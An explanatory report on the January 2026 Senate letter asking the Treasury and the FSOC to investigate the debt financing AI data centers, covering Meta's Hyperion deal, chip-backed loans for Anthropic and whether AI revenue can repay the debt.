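# The January 2026 Senate letter asking the US Treasury to investigate AI debt

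## What did the senators ask the Treasury to do?

On January 22, 2026, four Democratic US senators wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking him to formally investigate the debt that pays for artificial intelligence (AI) data centers. The senators were Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Tina Smith of Minnesota. They addressed Bessent as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system. In the eight-page letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they warned that AI companies might not earn enough to repay what they were borrowing, and that the losses could set off a wider financial crisis.

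### Who borrows, who lends and who watches

A data center is a building for housing and running large computer systems. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists the usual contents as servers, storage devices and network equipment in *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). In an AI data center, many of the servers hold specialized chips that train AI models or run them for customers.

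A company can pay for such a building in three ways. It can spend retained profit, which is money it has earned and kept. It can sell equity, or shares in itself, which give buyers a claim on future profits but no promise of repayment. Or it can take on debt, which it must repay in full, with interest due on set dates, regardless of how the business does.

How a company finances a data center determines who loses money if the building is worth less than it cost. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center that turns out to be worth $4 billion. If it used profit or equity, its shareholders bear the whole $6 billion loss. If it put in $2 billion, borrowed the other $8 billion and has no other income, the shareholders lose $2 billion and the lenders lose $4 billion. Those lenders may owe money to depositors, insurance policyholders or pensioners, in which case their losses concern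 financial regulators.

The condition "no other income" separates neoclouds from hyperscalers. Hyperscalers are very large cloud-computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that can repay lenders with profits from other businesses even if their data centers earn little. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out AI computing power, which they usually build with borrowed money, and they don't have profits from other businesses to repay it. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* notes that several cloud providers now borrow to build AI data centers, and that some experts think this debt adds to the risks in stock and lending markets.

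Some of the money comes from banks and buyers of public bonds, but a growing part comes from private credit, which means loans made by investment funds. These loans involve little public disclosure, so outsiders often can't look up how much a company owes or at what rate, as they usually can for a public bond.

Congress created the FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in response to the 2008 financial crisis, to spot dangers that no single regulator would see. Its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The same law created the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a Treasury office that gathers and studies financial data for the FSOC and can require financial companies to supply it. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that Congress set up the OFR because officials had found during the crisis that they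 lacked data, especially on the financial system outside traditional banks.

### The four requests

The senators asked the council's AI working group, which Bessent had announced the month before, to open a formal investigation into the risks that fast-growing AI debt poses to financial stability. They cited no section of law for this request and did not define "formal".

The senators asked the OFR to use its power to compel data from banks, insurance companies, private credit funds, real estate investment trusts (companies that own or finance property and pass most of the income to their shareholders) and any other financial institution involved in the deals. They did not ask for data from Meta, Oracle or CoreWeave, the borrowers whose deals they discussed at length. They wanted to fill a gap in information about the lenders and investors. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI,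 they wrote, while the debt is scattered across several kinds of institution and security, which makes it hard to work out where losses would fall.

The senators wanted the FSOC, once it had the data, to use its own powers to address any dangers it found and to recommend further steps to the financial regulators and Congress. They left almost all the details open, proposing no new rule and singling out no company for supervision.

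In their last request, the senators asked Bessent to confirm by February 13, 2026, that the FSOC had launched the investigation. This was the only request with a deadline, and it gave him 22 days to give what was effectively a yes-or-no answer. The senators set no date for findings and did not ask for a public report.

### The argument behind them

The senators argued that borrowing for AI could lead to a financial crisis. Technology companies had mostly paid for AI out of profits or by selling equity. But the companies could cover less than half of the nearly $3 trillion in data center spending expected by 2028, the senators wrote. For the rest, they were turning to bonds, private credit and securitization, which converts loans or lease payments into securities that investors can trade.

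The senators also argued that a growing share of AI financing moves through arrangements that make companies look less indebted than they are. Their main example was Hyperion, a data center that Meta is developing with the private credit firm Blue Owl Capital. The companies raised the money through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity set up to own the project and borrow for it. Meta will rent the finished building from the SPV, and the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. In the senators' view, this hides Meta's true financial condition and lets it borrow more than it otherwise could.

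The senators thought AI income was far too small to repay all this debt. They compared about $60 billion of AI revenue in 2025 with $400 billion of spending that year. They also doubted that revenue would catch up with spending, because AI chips may become obsolete sooner than the companies assume. A company would then have to buy new chips before it had earned back the cost of the old ones.

The fourth claim, that the lenders and the AI companies are too closely connected for losses to stay put, is the longest in the letter, and the senators told it as a sequence:

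1. The neoclouds miss their revenue targets and cannot pay, which hurts the private credit funds and other institutions that lent to them.
2. Investors take the failures as a sign, lower their expectations for AI revenue in general, and mark down the shares and debt of the whole sector.
3. Those who lend for short periods to institutions holding a lot of AI debt refuse to renew, which is a run in the same sense as a run on a bank.
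4. Institutions sell assets in a hurry and cut back their lending, and businesses and households with no connection to AI lose credit, sales and jobs.

Deals among the AI companies would make the first step worse. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, which fills its data centers with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also promised to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. The senators argued that such circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is and leaves each company dependent on the next. They added that even without a financial crisis, a bursting bubble could hurt the retirement savings of people who hold AI shares and the budgets of states and towns that rely on the industry.

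Finally, they accused AI companies of seeking public money in advance. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked the Trump administration for tax credits and loans, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the federal government could "backstop" its data center investments, a remark the company then tried to walk back. Unlike the other four claims, this one concerns who might pay for losses rather than how they would spread. The trade publication Bisnow's article *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt Deals* identified fear of a taxpayer bailout as one of the senators' two main concerns, along with early signs of stress in the debt.

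The claim about revenue is the most important of the five. If AI companies earn enough to pay their debts, using an SPV is little worse than an odd accounting choice, and no losses spread through the connections between lenders. The senators seem to have known this, since they used "if" or "could" in nearly every sentence about contagion.

### Why January 2026

Officials had been voicing milder versions of this concern for weeks. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the Federal Reserve published a survey on November 7, 2025, in which 23 professionals at banks and other financial firms named sentiment toward AI as a new risk to financial stability. Two weeks later Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said that AI firms might be borrowing more from public and private markets, which would increase losses if sentiment toward AI worsened. Treasury Today quoted him as saying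 he would watch the trend "closely". The senators cited Jefferson, along with similar warnings from the Bank of England in December and from researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, on January 7.

House Democrats had also raised the issue before the senators did. On November 18, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wrote to the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible AI bubble, as his office announced in *Congressman Subramanyam Calls For Investigation to Assess and Prepare For Impacts* (2025). On November 20, Rep. Bill Foster of Illinois and 21 colleagues sent Bessent a letter that more closely resembled the senators' letter. Six of the 22 were the senior Democrats on House subcommittees, including those for financial institutions, capital markets and insurance.

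Foster had explained his reasons to Punchbowl News a few days earlier, for *House Dems prep AI warning to FSOC* (2025). He estimated the "mispriced assets" in AI at several trillion dollars, about as much as the mispricing of real estate before the 2008 crisis, which he put at $5 trillion. He said the correction that followed the real estate mispricing came to $10 trillion or $12 trillion.

In their letter, the House members asked the FSOC to convene a working group of financial, technology and economic experts to assess how sensitive the financial system would be to a rapid fall in the value of AI companies and infrastructure (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2025). They wanted a briefing within 90 days on the group's findings and any emergency plans it recommended. They also wanted the FSOC to include as much of the analysis as possible in its annual report for 2025.

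Both letters raise concerns about hidden borrowing, circular deals, aging chips and too few companies at the center. The House members started by asking what would happen if prices fell, while the senators started by asking what would happen if borrowers could not repay their loans. Foster's group also discussed the technology in more detail, pointing out, for example, that hardware bought to train large models may be poorly suited to the everyday running of smaller ones. They added that investors often assume both that AI will quickly replace knowledge workers and that the market price of those workers' labor will hold steady, which may be contradictory. The senators left out these points but added the charge about public support.

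The senators made a tougher demand of Bessent than the House members did. Foster's group in the House asked the FSOC to "map exposures" and "close data gaps" but never mentioned the OFR or its power to compel, which was the basis of the senators' request. Unlike the senators, the House members asked for a report back to Congress by a fixed date. Their 90 days ended on February 18, five days after the senators' own deadline.

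Between the two letters, the FSOC met on December 11 and approved its annual report. Most of the AI chapter in the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) concerns how banks and regulators might use AI. The council gave one sentence to the subject Foster had raised, saying that financial institutions should keep monitoring and managing their exposure to AI-related companies because the valuations rest on strong forecasts of future earnings. But the council had now formed an AI working group, whose tasks included examining mismatches between AI investment and adoption, and dependencies in credit, according to the meeting minutes (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025). So by January the senators could address a request to a body whose mandate at least touched on their subject.

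### A quarrel about what the council is for

The senators told Bessent that in 2025 the FSOC had served as "a coordination hub for President Trump's Wall Street deregulation agenda" and had failed in its mission. Warren had made the complaint at more length in a December 10 letter, which the Malay Mail (2025) quoted. She wrote that the council was meeting less often than ever before, and that deregulation was a standing item on the agenda at its rare meetings.

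Bessent would hardly deny that the council has changed direction, though he would dispute the word "failed". On December 11 he announced that the council would pay more attention to economic growth and to the "undue burdens" of strict financial rules, Reuters reported. In the letter that opens the annual report, he argues that growth itself protects the financial system, because when incomes rise, debts shrink relative to earnings and loans perform better. In his view, a rule that slows growth can therefore weaken stability even if it makes one bank or market safer.

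The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* (2026), published the day before the senators' deadline, supports both sides. It bears out much of Warren's factual complaint. Under Bessent, the FSOC had taken a more "hands off" approach: it had released no reports on financial stability topics, narrowed its annual report, and cut its own budget and the OFR's. The analysts also observed that bursts of short-term growth have often preceded crashes, as in 1929 and in the housing boom that ended in 2008. But they noted that the dot-com bust of 2001 brought only a mild recession, and that regulators find it hard to tell a bubble from a justified boom while it is happening, naming AI as a current example.

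The senators' second request asked a shrinking office, the OFR, to collect a large amount of new data from some of the least transparent lenders in the country. The OFR employed 196 people in fiscal 2025 and expected to have 72 in fiscal 2026, according to Brookings. Foster had raised the staffing problem in November, when he told Punchbowl News that the study would be an excellent task for the FSOC, "assuming that FSOC still has a staff". His office's *Foster Introduces Legislation to Safeguard U.S. Financial System* (2026) describes the bill he introduced on January 16, six days before the senators wrote, to set minimum budgets and staffing for the FSOC and the OFR.

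The senators also could not force Bessent to answer by February 13, or at all, because a letter from individual senators has no legal force. A Senate committee can issue subpoenas, but its minority cannot do so alone. Republicans held the Senate majority, and Warren signed as ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party, of the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs.

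## How do AI companies borrow to build data centers?

In the letter that the Senate Banking Committee posted, the senators told Bessent they expected the companies to cover $1.4 trillion of the nearly $3 trillion in spending by 2028 and to have to find the other $1.6 trillion elsewhere. They expected $800 billion to come from private credit funds, $200 billion from bond buyers, $150 billion from securitizations, and $350 billion from private equity and other sources. These amounts total $1.5 trillion, which leaves $100 billion unaccounted for.

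The discrepancy looks like rounding. The breakdown came from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Its *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025) forecast $2.9 trillion of spending and a gap of $1.5 trillion. If you round the spending up to $3 trillion before subtracting $1.4 trillion, the gap grows to $1.6 trillion. FT Alphaville's *What’ll happen if we spend nearly $3tn on data centres*, one of the senators' sources, gives the gap as $1.5 trillion and credits Morgan Stanley for the figure.

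### How solid the forecast is

Morgan Stanley's forecast is broader than the senators described. It covers worldwide spending from 2025 through 2028, including about $1.7 trillion in the United States. About $425 billion is for computing unrelated to AI. More than half of the total, $1.6 trillion, is for chips and servers, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings. The senators also wrote that private credit would supply $800 billion "over the next two years", but Morgan Stanley forecast that amount over four years.

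The companies could afford more than the $1.4 trillion. Patkar and colleagues expected the hyperscalers to take in almost $3 trillion of cash from their operations over the four years, roughly the full cost of the world's data centers. They assumed the companies would invest $1.6 trillion, borrow $200 billion of it by selling bonds, and keep the rest of their cash for shareholders, acquisitions and reserves. That leaves $1.3 trillion of data centers for others to build, such as property developers, who often rent them to the hyperscalers. So the gap arises partly because rich companies prefer to rent and partly because poorer ones have to borrow, and the senators' argument is much stronger for the poorer ones.

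The split between private credit and "other" money is the weakest part of the forecast. After subtracting the hyperscalers' cash, the bonds and the securitizations, the analysts had $1.15 trillion left. They assigned 70% of it to private credit and 30% to everything else, based on the usual mix of debt and equity in construction projects and on a few deals they had seen. On Morgan Stanley's podcast *Thoughts on the Market*, Patkar called the 30% share, about $350 billion, a "plug", meaning a number that makes the sum come out right. It includes private equity, venture capital and government money as well as bank loans, so up to a quarter of the supposed borrowing gap may not be debt. In the written forecast, the analysts warn that such projections involve "admittedly some guesswork".

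JPMorgan's strategists expected AI hyperscalers to need about $1.5 trillion of highly rated bonds over five years, according to InvestmentNews' *AI's $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025), while Morgan Stanley had expected $200 billion over four. Morgan Stanley's figure already looked low when the senators wrote their letter. They noted that Meta alone had announced a bond sale of up to $30 billion in October 2025, which would be 15% of the forecast. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) put hyperscalers' spending on AI and data centers at $5.3 trillion by 2030. The economist Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, was still using Morgan Stanley's forecast in August.

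### Bonds, loans and securities

The simplest way for a large company to borrow is to sell corporate bonds, on which it usually pays only interest until the full sum falls due. Most hyperscaler bonds are unsecured, which means the buyers have no claim on any particular data center, but the company must pay them from whatever income it has. That makes the bonds safe for buyers and therefore cheap for the company. Patkar and colleagues put the interest at about 5% a year in mid-2025, and estimated that three large technology companies could borrow more than $500 billion this way without endangering their credit ratings. They thought the companies would borrow less than that, because shareholders might dislike so much debt on the balance sheet.

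A private credit loan usually depends on one project. A developer creates an SPV to own a planned data center and signs a tenant. A fund then lends to the SPV, with the building and the lease as security. Once the tenant moves in, its rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the project fails, the fund can take the building but normally has no claim on the developer's other property. The fund relies mainly on the tenant, so a developer with little money of its own can borrow on good terms if Microsoft or Meta has signed the lease.

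The length of the lease matters as much as who the tenant is. Suppose an SPV borrows $8 billion at 7% and collects $900 million a year in rent after expenses. In the first year, $560 million of the rent goes to interest and $340 million reduces the loan. If the rent stays the same, the SPV needs more than 14 years to repay the loan. If the tenant leaves after ten, the SPV still owes about $3.3 billion, and repayment depends on someone else renting or buying the building for enough to cover it.

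Lenders can deal with that danger by asking for a residual value guarantee. The tenant, or another company with good credit, promises that the building will be worth at least an agreed sum on a certain date and pays the difference if it isn't. In the example, a guarantee of $3.3 billion at year ten would protect the lender completely. If the building then sold for $2 billion, the guarantor would owe $1.3 billion.

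A company that rents out computing power rather than whole buildings can borrow against a take-or-pay contract, in which the customer agrees to pay for a certain amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. The lender then has to consider whether the customer can pay, but not how much the machines are used. Some customers make weaker commitments. Meta, for example, disclosed in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that it might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, minus whatever the provider sells to other customers.

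A loan can also use the chips as its main security. An SPV borrows the money to buy them, rents them to an AI company and repays its lenders from the rent. If the AI company stops paying, the SPV can take back the chips and sell them. Chips are easier to move than a building, but they lose value faster, so lenders want earlier repayment or a guarantee from someone else.

Securitization usually comes later, once a data center has a tenant who pays rent. The developer often pays for construction with a bank loan that falls due in a few years. To replace that loan, the developer transfers the building or its lease payments to an SPV, which sells securities to investors and uses the proceeds to pay off the bank. The SPV then passes the rent to the investors. The securities may come in layers, with the safest layer paid first and the riskiest paid last at a higher rate of interest.

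Data center securities come in two main kinds. Asset-backed securities (ABS) pay investors from assets such as the leases, while commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) pay them from mortgages on the buildings. Patkar and colleagues estimated that the market was worth about $50 billion in July 2025, two-thirds of it ABS. Developers had paid an average of about 5.5% on the ABS since 2022, close to what highly rated companies pay on their bonds. The analysts doubted that the developers could have earned such ratings themselves, though their tenants had.

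One data center may be financed in several of these markets in turn, starting with a bank or private credit loan and ending with a security. Adding up every deal therefore counts some data centers twice. Forecasts can also undercount, and the Morgan Stanley analysts warned that their estimates might miss some financing when it shifts from one form to another.

### Hyperion

Hyperion, the senators' main example, is a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Its financing combines an SPV, a lease, a private bond sale and a residual value guarantee. Meta (2025) announced the main terms on October 21, 2025.

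A joint venture owns the campus. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%, and they promised to pay for construction in those proportions. They expected the buildings and the power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion, or roughly $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. Meta contributed land and half-built structures. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

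Beignet Investor, the holding company for Blue Owl's 80% of the venture, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for the project. The senators wrote that Meta and Blue Owl had raised "nearly $30 billion of mostly debt" through an SPV that they owned together. The amount is about right, but the senators treated the venture, which the two companies own together, and Beignet, which borrowed the money, as one entity. They also wrote that PIMCO, a large bond investor, "securitizes the debt". Meta named PIMCO as one of the buyers of the bonds and Morgan Stanley as the only bank running the sale. Morgan Stanley also advised Meta on the deal, three months after its analysts had recommended this kind of financing.

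Meta will start paying rent in 2029. The venture can then pass money up to Beignet, which pays the bondholders. Until then, the interest presumably has to come from the money raised at the start. Meta reports an initial lease commitment of $12.31 billion, or about $3 billion a year for four years. After that, it can leave or renew the lease for up to 20 years in total.

The initial rent is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, so no careful investor would have bought the bonds based on the lease alone. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion across the campus and falls over time. If Meta ends or declines to renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the property's value at that time and the guaranteed value.

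For example, Meta might leave the whole campus when the guaranteed value has dropped to $24 billion. If the campus were then worth only $10 billion, because few other companies wanted a data center of that size in rural Louisiana, Meta would owe up to $14 billion. If it were worth $25 billion, Meta would owe nothing. The bondholders would have a good chance of getting their money back in both cases, but in the first they would depend on Meta for most of it. The guarantee "made all the difference" in setting off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

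### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

US accounting rules sometimes require a company to add another entity's assets and debts to its own balance sheet, even if the company owns only a small part of that entity. For an entity like the Hyperion venture, a company must do this if it is the "primary beneficiary", meaning that it controls the decisions that most affect the entity's financial performance and stands to absorb significant losses or receive significant gains from the entity.

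Meta has a lot to lose at Hyperion, so its argument for keeping the venture off its balance sheet depends on its lack of control. Meta judged that the most important decisions concern "remarketing" the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Because Meta does not have the power to make those decisions, it concluded that it was not the primary beneficiary and did not consolidate the venture's assets and debts.

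Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted this accounting but marked it as a "critical audit matter", a label for the hardest judgments in an audit. Meta manages the construction, will manage the property and has leased all of it, so there is nothing to remarket while Meta stays. Yet the accounting depends on treating Meta's departure as the event that matters most. Meta also considers it improbable that it will ever have to pay under the guarantee. The two positions are compatible, because Meta could leave a campus that had kept its value.

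The rent isn't on Meta's balance sheet because the lease hasn't begun. A company generally records a lease as a liability when it can start using the property, which for Hyperion is 2029. The short first term also keeps the reported commitment down, because the $12.31 billion covers only four years of rent, although Meta might stay for 20.

### Does Meta conceal its condition?

Meta's filing is the best test of the senators' charge that the deal "conceals the company's true financial condition". At the end of March 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss from Hyperion at $45.99 billion. That includes its stake, the initial rent, the construction money it still owed and the full guarantee. Only the stake, at $2.37 billion, appears on the balance sheet.

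Meta would lose the maximum only in an extreme case, where it paid all of the initial rent and then abandoned a worthless campus. But an investor who reads the notes to the accounts can find Meta's exposure and see that it is larger than the venture's entire construction budget.

The same notes contain much bigger sums than Hyperion:

| What Meta reported at the end of March 2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
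| Long-term debt on the balance sheet | $58.75 billion |
| Leases that had not yet started | $182.88 billion |
| Other contracts it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, data centers and devices | $237.67 billion |

The last two rows show off-balance-sheet obligations, which together are about seven times the debt. They differ from debt because Meta will receive buildings, machines and computing power in return, and some of the payments are decades away, but Meta must pay even if AI falls short of expectations. In April it signed further contracts worth about $24 billion.

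So "conceals" is too strong, because Meta had publicly announced the ownership split, the four-year lease and the guarantee before the senators wrote. The senators had a better point about appearances, since Meta's reported debt leaves out most of what it has promised to pay. They were also right that the details are hard to get. The notes give no schedule for how the guaranteed value falls, and they refer only to "certain other conditions" for a payment. A regulator also can't learn from them which insurers, pension funds or other investors hold the Beignet bonds, because Meta has to report only its own exposure. To find that out, collecting data from the lenders, as the senators suggested, makes more sense than demanding more from Meta.

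The senators argued that the structure lets Meta borrow more, and pointed out that Meta sold $30 billion of bonds only days after the Hyperion announcement. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives this argument some support, explaining that off-balance-sheet deals let hyperscalers build without raising the debt ratios on which their credit ratings depend. But the timing of the bond sale proves little, because Meta earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone and could probably have sold those bonds with Hyperion on its books, perhaps at a slightly higher rate.

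### The case for these deals

Meta said it chose the deal for speed and flexibility. It does not know how much computing power it will need in the 2030s, and a four-year lease lets it leave if it needs less than it expected. If it owned the building, it would have to find a buyer. The guarantee removes some of that flexibility, especially in the early years, when the guaranteed value is about equal to the cost of construction. As the guaranteed value falls, more of the risk passes to Blue Owl and the bondholders, who carry all of it after 16 years.

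Lenders also like to tie a debt to a particular asset. An insurance company that will owe pensions for decades wants steady payments over a similar period, and a long lease to a company like Meta can provide them. The borrower can use the yearly rent to pay off the debt gradually, whereas a company that sells ordinary bonds has to repay or refinance the whole sum when they fall due. This arrangement only works if the tenant stays or the guarantor pays.

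Such financing is cheaper for a developer than selling shares or borrowing without a famous tenant, but it is usually not cheaper for the hyperscaler. In mid-2025, Patkar and colleagues compared the roughly 5% that highly rated companies paid on bonds with the yield on leasing a data center from a developer, which was typically in the high single digits or above 10%. A hyperscaler that rents pays extra for flexibility, speed or a balance sheet with less debt. The senators saw only the debt motive, while the companies prefer to talk about flexibility and speed.

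### Borrowing against Anthropic's chips

A deal in June 2026 used many of the same tools for a company without Meta's profits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, wanted more than a gigawatt of additional computing capacity. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced that it was leading $35 billion of financing, with the investment firm Blackstone and several banks as partners. An Apollo executive called the deal "the largest private financing ever executed".

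The money buys tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google develops with the chip designer Broadcom. An SPV owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. The investors do not hand over the $35 billion at once, but supply it over several years as the equipment is ready. 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an article for Wallstreetcn based on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the layers:

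| Layer | Amount | Yearly return | Backed by Broadcom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point more than US government debt | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever remains | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes. The buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, an insurer that Apollo owns. Another part of Apollo provided the equity and so owns the SPV. Equity makes up only about 2% of the total, so almost any loss that Broadcom does not cover would reach the lenders.

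Broadcom's promise explains how the SPV could borrow $30 billion so cheaply. If Anthropic fails to pay its rent for long enough, the SPV sells the chips. If the sale brings in too little to repay the A1 and A2 notes, Broadcom pays the whole difference. Suppose the SPV still owes $20 billion on the A notes and $4 billion on the B notes, and the chips sell for $12 billion. The A noteholders receive the $12 billion, and Broadcom pays them the other $8 billion. The B noteholders get nothing. That risk is a large part of why they earn 8.5%, though they would want a higher rate than the A noteholders even if the A notes had no guarantee, because the A noteholders are repaid first.

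Broadcom described the promise slightly differently in its own quarterly report and did not name Anthropic. It said it was backing a customer's lease payments over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The exposure grows as the equipment comes into service and shrinks as the customer pays. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment to reduce its loss. At the rate Broadcom's business was generating cash that spring, the maximum equals almost nine months' worth, so paying it would hurt the company but probably not bankrupt it.

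The two deals share a design, and 董 compares Broadcom's guarantee to Meta's at Hyperion. At Hyperion, Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. Its guarantee protects investors if Meta decides to leave, but does little for them if Meta runs out of money. For Anthropic's chips, the guarantor is a separate company, Broadcom, and the guarantee covers Anthropic's failure to pay. The A noteholders lose money only if Anthropic stops paying, the chips sell for too little and Broadcom can't cover the rest.

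Those three misfortunes could easily happen together, however, because Broadcom sells AI chips. A collapse in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic's income, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's own profits. A supplier's guarantee of its customer's payments is also a form of circular financing, which the senators had criticized in the case of Nvidia and CoreWeave. Lenders also have less time with chips than with Hyperion's buildings. Anthropic's leases run for five years, and the debt has to shrink quickly enough to stay below the falling value of the equipment.

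Even so, in October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide another $63 billion for Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The two packages total $98 billion for one AI company. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley's analysts expected private credit to supply about eight times that much to data centers worldwide over four years.

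## Can AI revenue repay the debt?

The senators gave Bessent several figures to show that AI revenue falls far short of AI spending. They compared $60 billion of revenue in 2025 with $400 billion of spending. An analyst writing for the investment firm Praetorian Capital estimated that the industry needed $320 billion to $480 billion of revenue to break even on that year's spending. Another analyst estimated that customers would have to buy about $800 billion of AI products to give a good return on the equipment from 2023 and 2024 alone. The senators also cited an MIT finding that 95% of companies had seen no measurable return from generative AI.

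### What the comparisons leave out

The first comparison sets one year's revenue against equipment that should earn money for several years. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data center that brings in $2.5 billion a year, after running costs, for ten years. That is a good investment, even though the first year's income covers only a quarter of the cost. But the comparison also overstates the money available to repay debt, because AI companies have to pay for electricity and staff out of their revenue first.

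The break-even range is a better test, but it depends heavily on assumptions about how long the equipment lasts and how much revenue is left after running costs. Suppose $400 billion of equipment wears out evenly over five years, which costs $80 billion a year. If a quarter of revenue is left after running costs, the industry needs $320 billion a year in revenue to cover that. If the equipment lasts only three years and four months, the industry needs $480 billion at the same margin. But if it lasts five years and half of the revenue is left, $160 billion is enough. These figures exclude interest.

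The senators' weakest comparison is between OpenAI's expected $20 billion of annualized revenue and the $500 billion cost of Stargate, which they called OpenAI's "first data center". Stargate is a program with several sites. The first opened in Texas in 2025, and the headline of the news story the senators cited mentions others in New Mexico and Ohio. They also compared one year's revenue with construction costs that will be paid over many years. A fairer comparison would spread the $500 billion over four years, but that is still $125 billion a year, about six times OpenAI's expected revenue.

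The $20 billion figure overstates OpenAI's 2025 revenue because it is annualized. Annualized revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is more than it earned over the year. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion and its operating loss was $20.92 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, which relies on figures that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified.

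### The 95% finding

The MIT figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). NANDA is an MIT Media Lab project that develops technology for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to PPC Land, its researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

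The MIT researchers found that 60% of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use. They counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Penn (2025) adds in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* that the researchers observed the projects for only six months.

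So 80% of the organizations had never piloted such a tool and could not have failed at it. Wiblin pointed out in a video for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a quarter of those that had run a pilot succeeded. He also noted that 5% of 52 organizations is only two or three. One more success would have raised the success rate by about two percentage points.

Critics have objected to the definition of success as much as to the sample. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) reports that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and could not work out where the 95% came from. Werbach also noted that a project the researchers counted as "unsuccessful" may still have produced some return. BigDATAwire made the same objection. The researchers described the figures as "directionally accurate" and said they came from interviews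 rather than companies' official reports.

Wiblin also objected that the four researchers who wrote the report were developing AI agents and recommended them as the remedy. That is a good reason to distrust the remedy, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. He also overstated the custom tools' success when he said that a quarter of them rapidly turned a profit. A tool could count as a success by raising productivity, and the researchers relied on what its users told them.

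The senators represented the report accurately, as its summary states that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return". But even if the figure is correct, it is weak evidence about whether AI companies can repay their debts. It covers custom tools, while much of the industry's revenue comes from general products such as ChatGPT. MIT NANDA found that nearly 40% of organizations had deployed general tools, and that workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used AI tools they had obtained themselves.

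By contrast, about 75% of companies in a Wharton survey reported positive returns from generative AI, according to Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*. That figure has its own weakness. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), by Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, describes a 15-minute online survey of US business leaders, many of whom presumably had a hand in the spending they were judging. For a lender, the amounts customers pay are more useful than either survey.

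### Revenue since the letter

Those sums have grown quickly. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the latest quarterly results for the two largest independent AI developers. The last row includes a later figure for Anthropic from *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
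| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Annualized revenue | About $50 billion (end of September) | About $81 billion (end of October) |

Together, the two companies were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $131 billion a year, more than twice what the senators expected for the whole industry in 2025.

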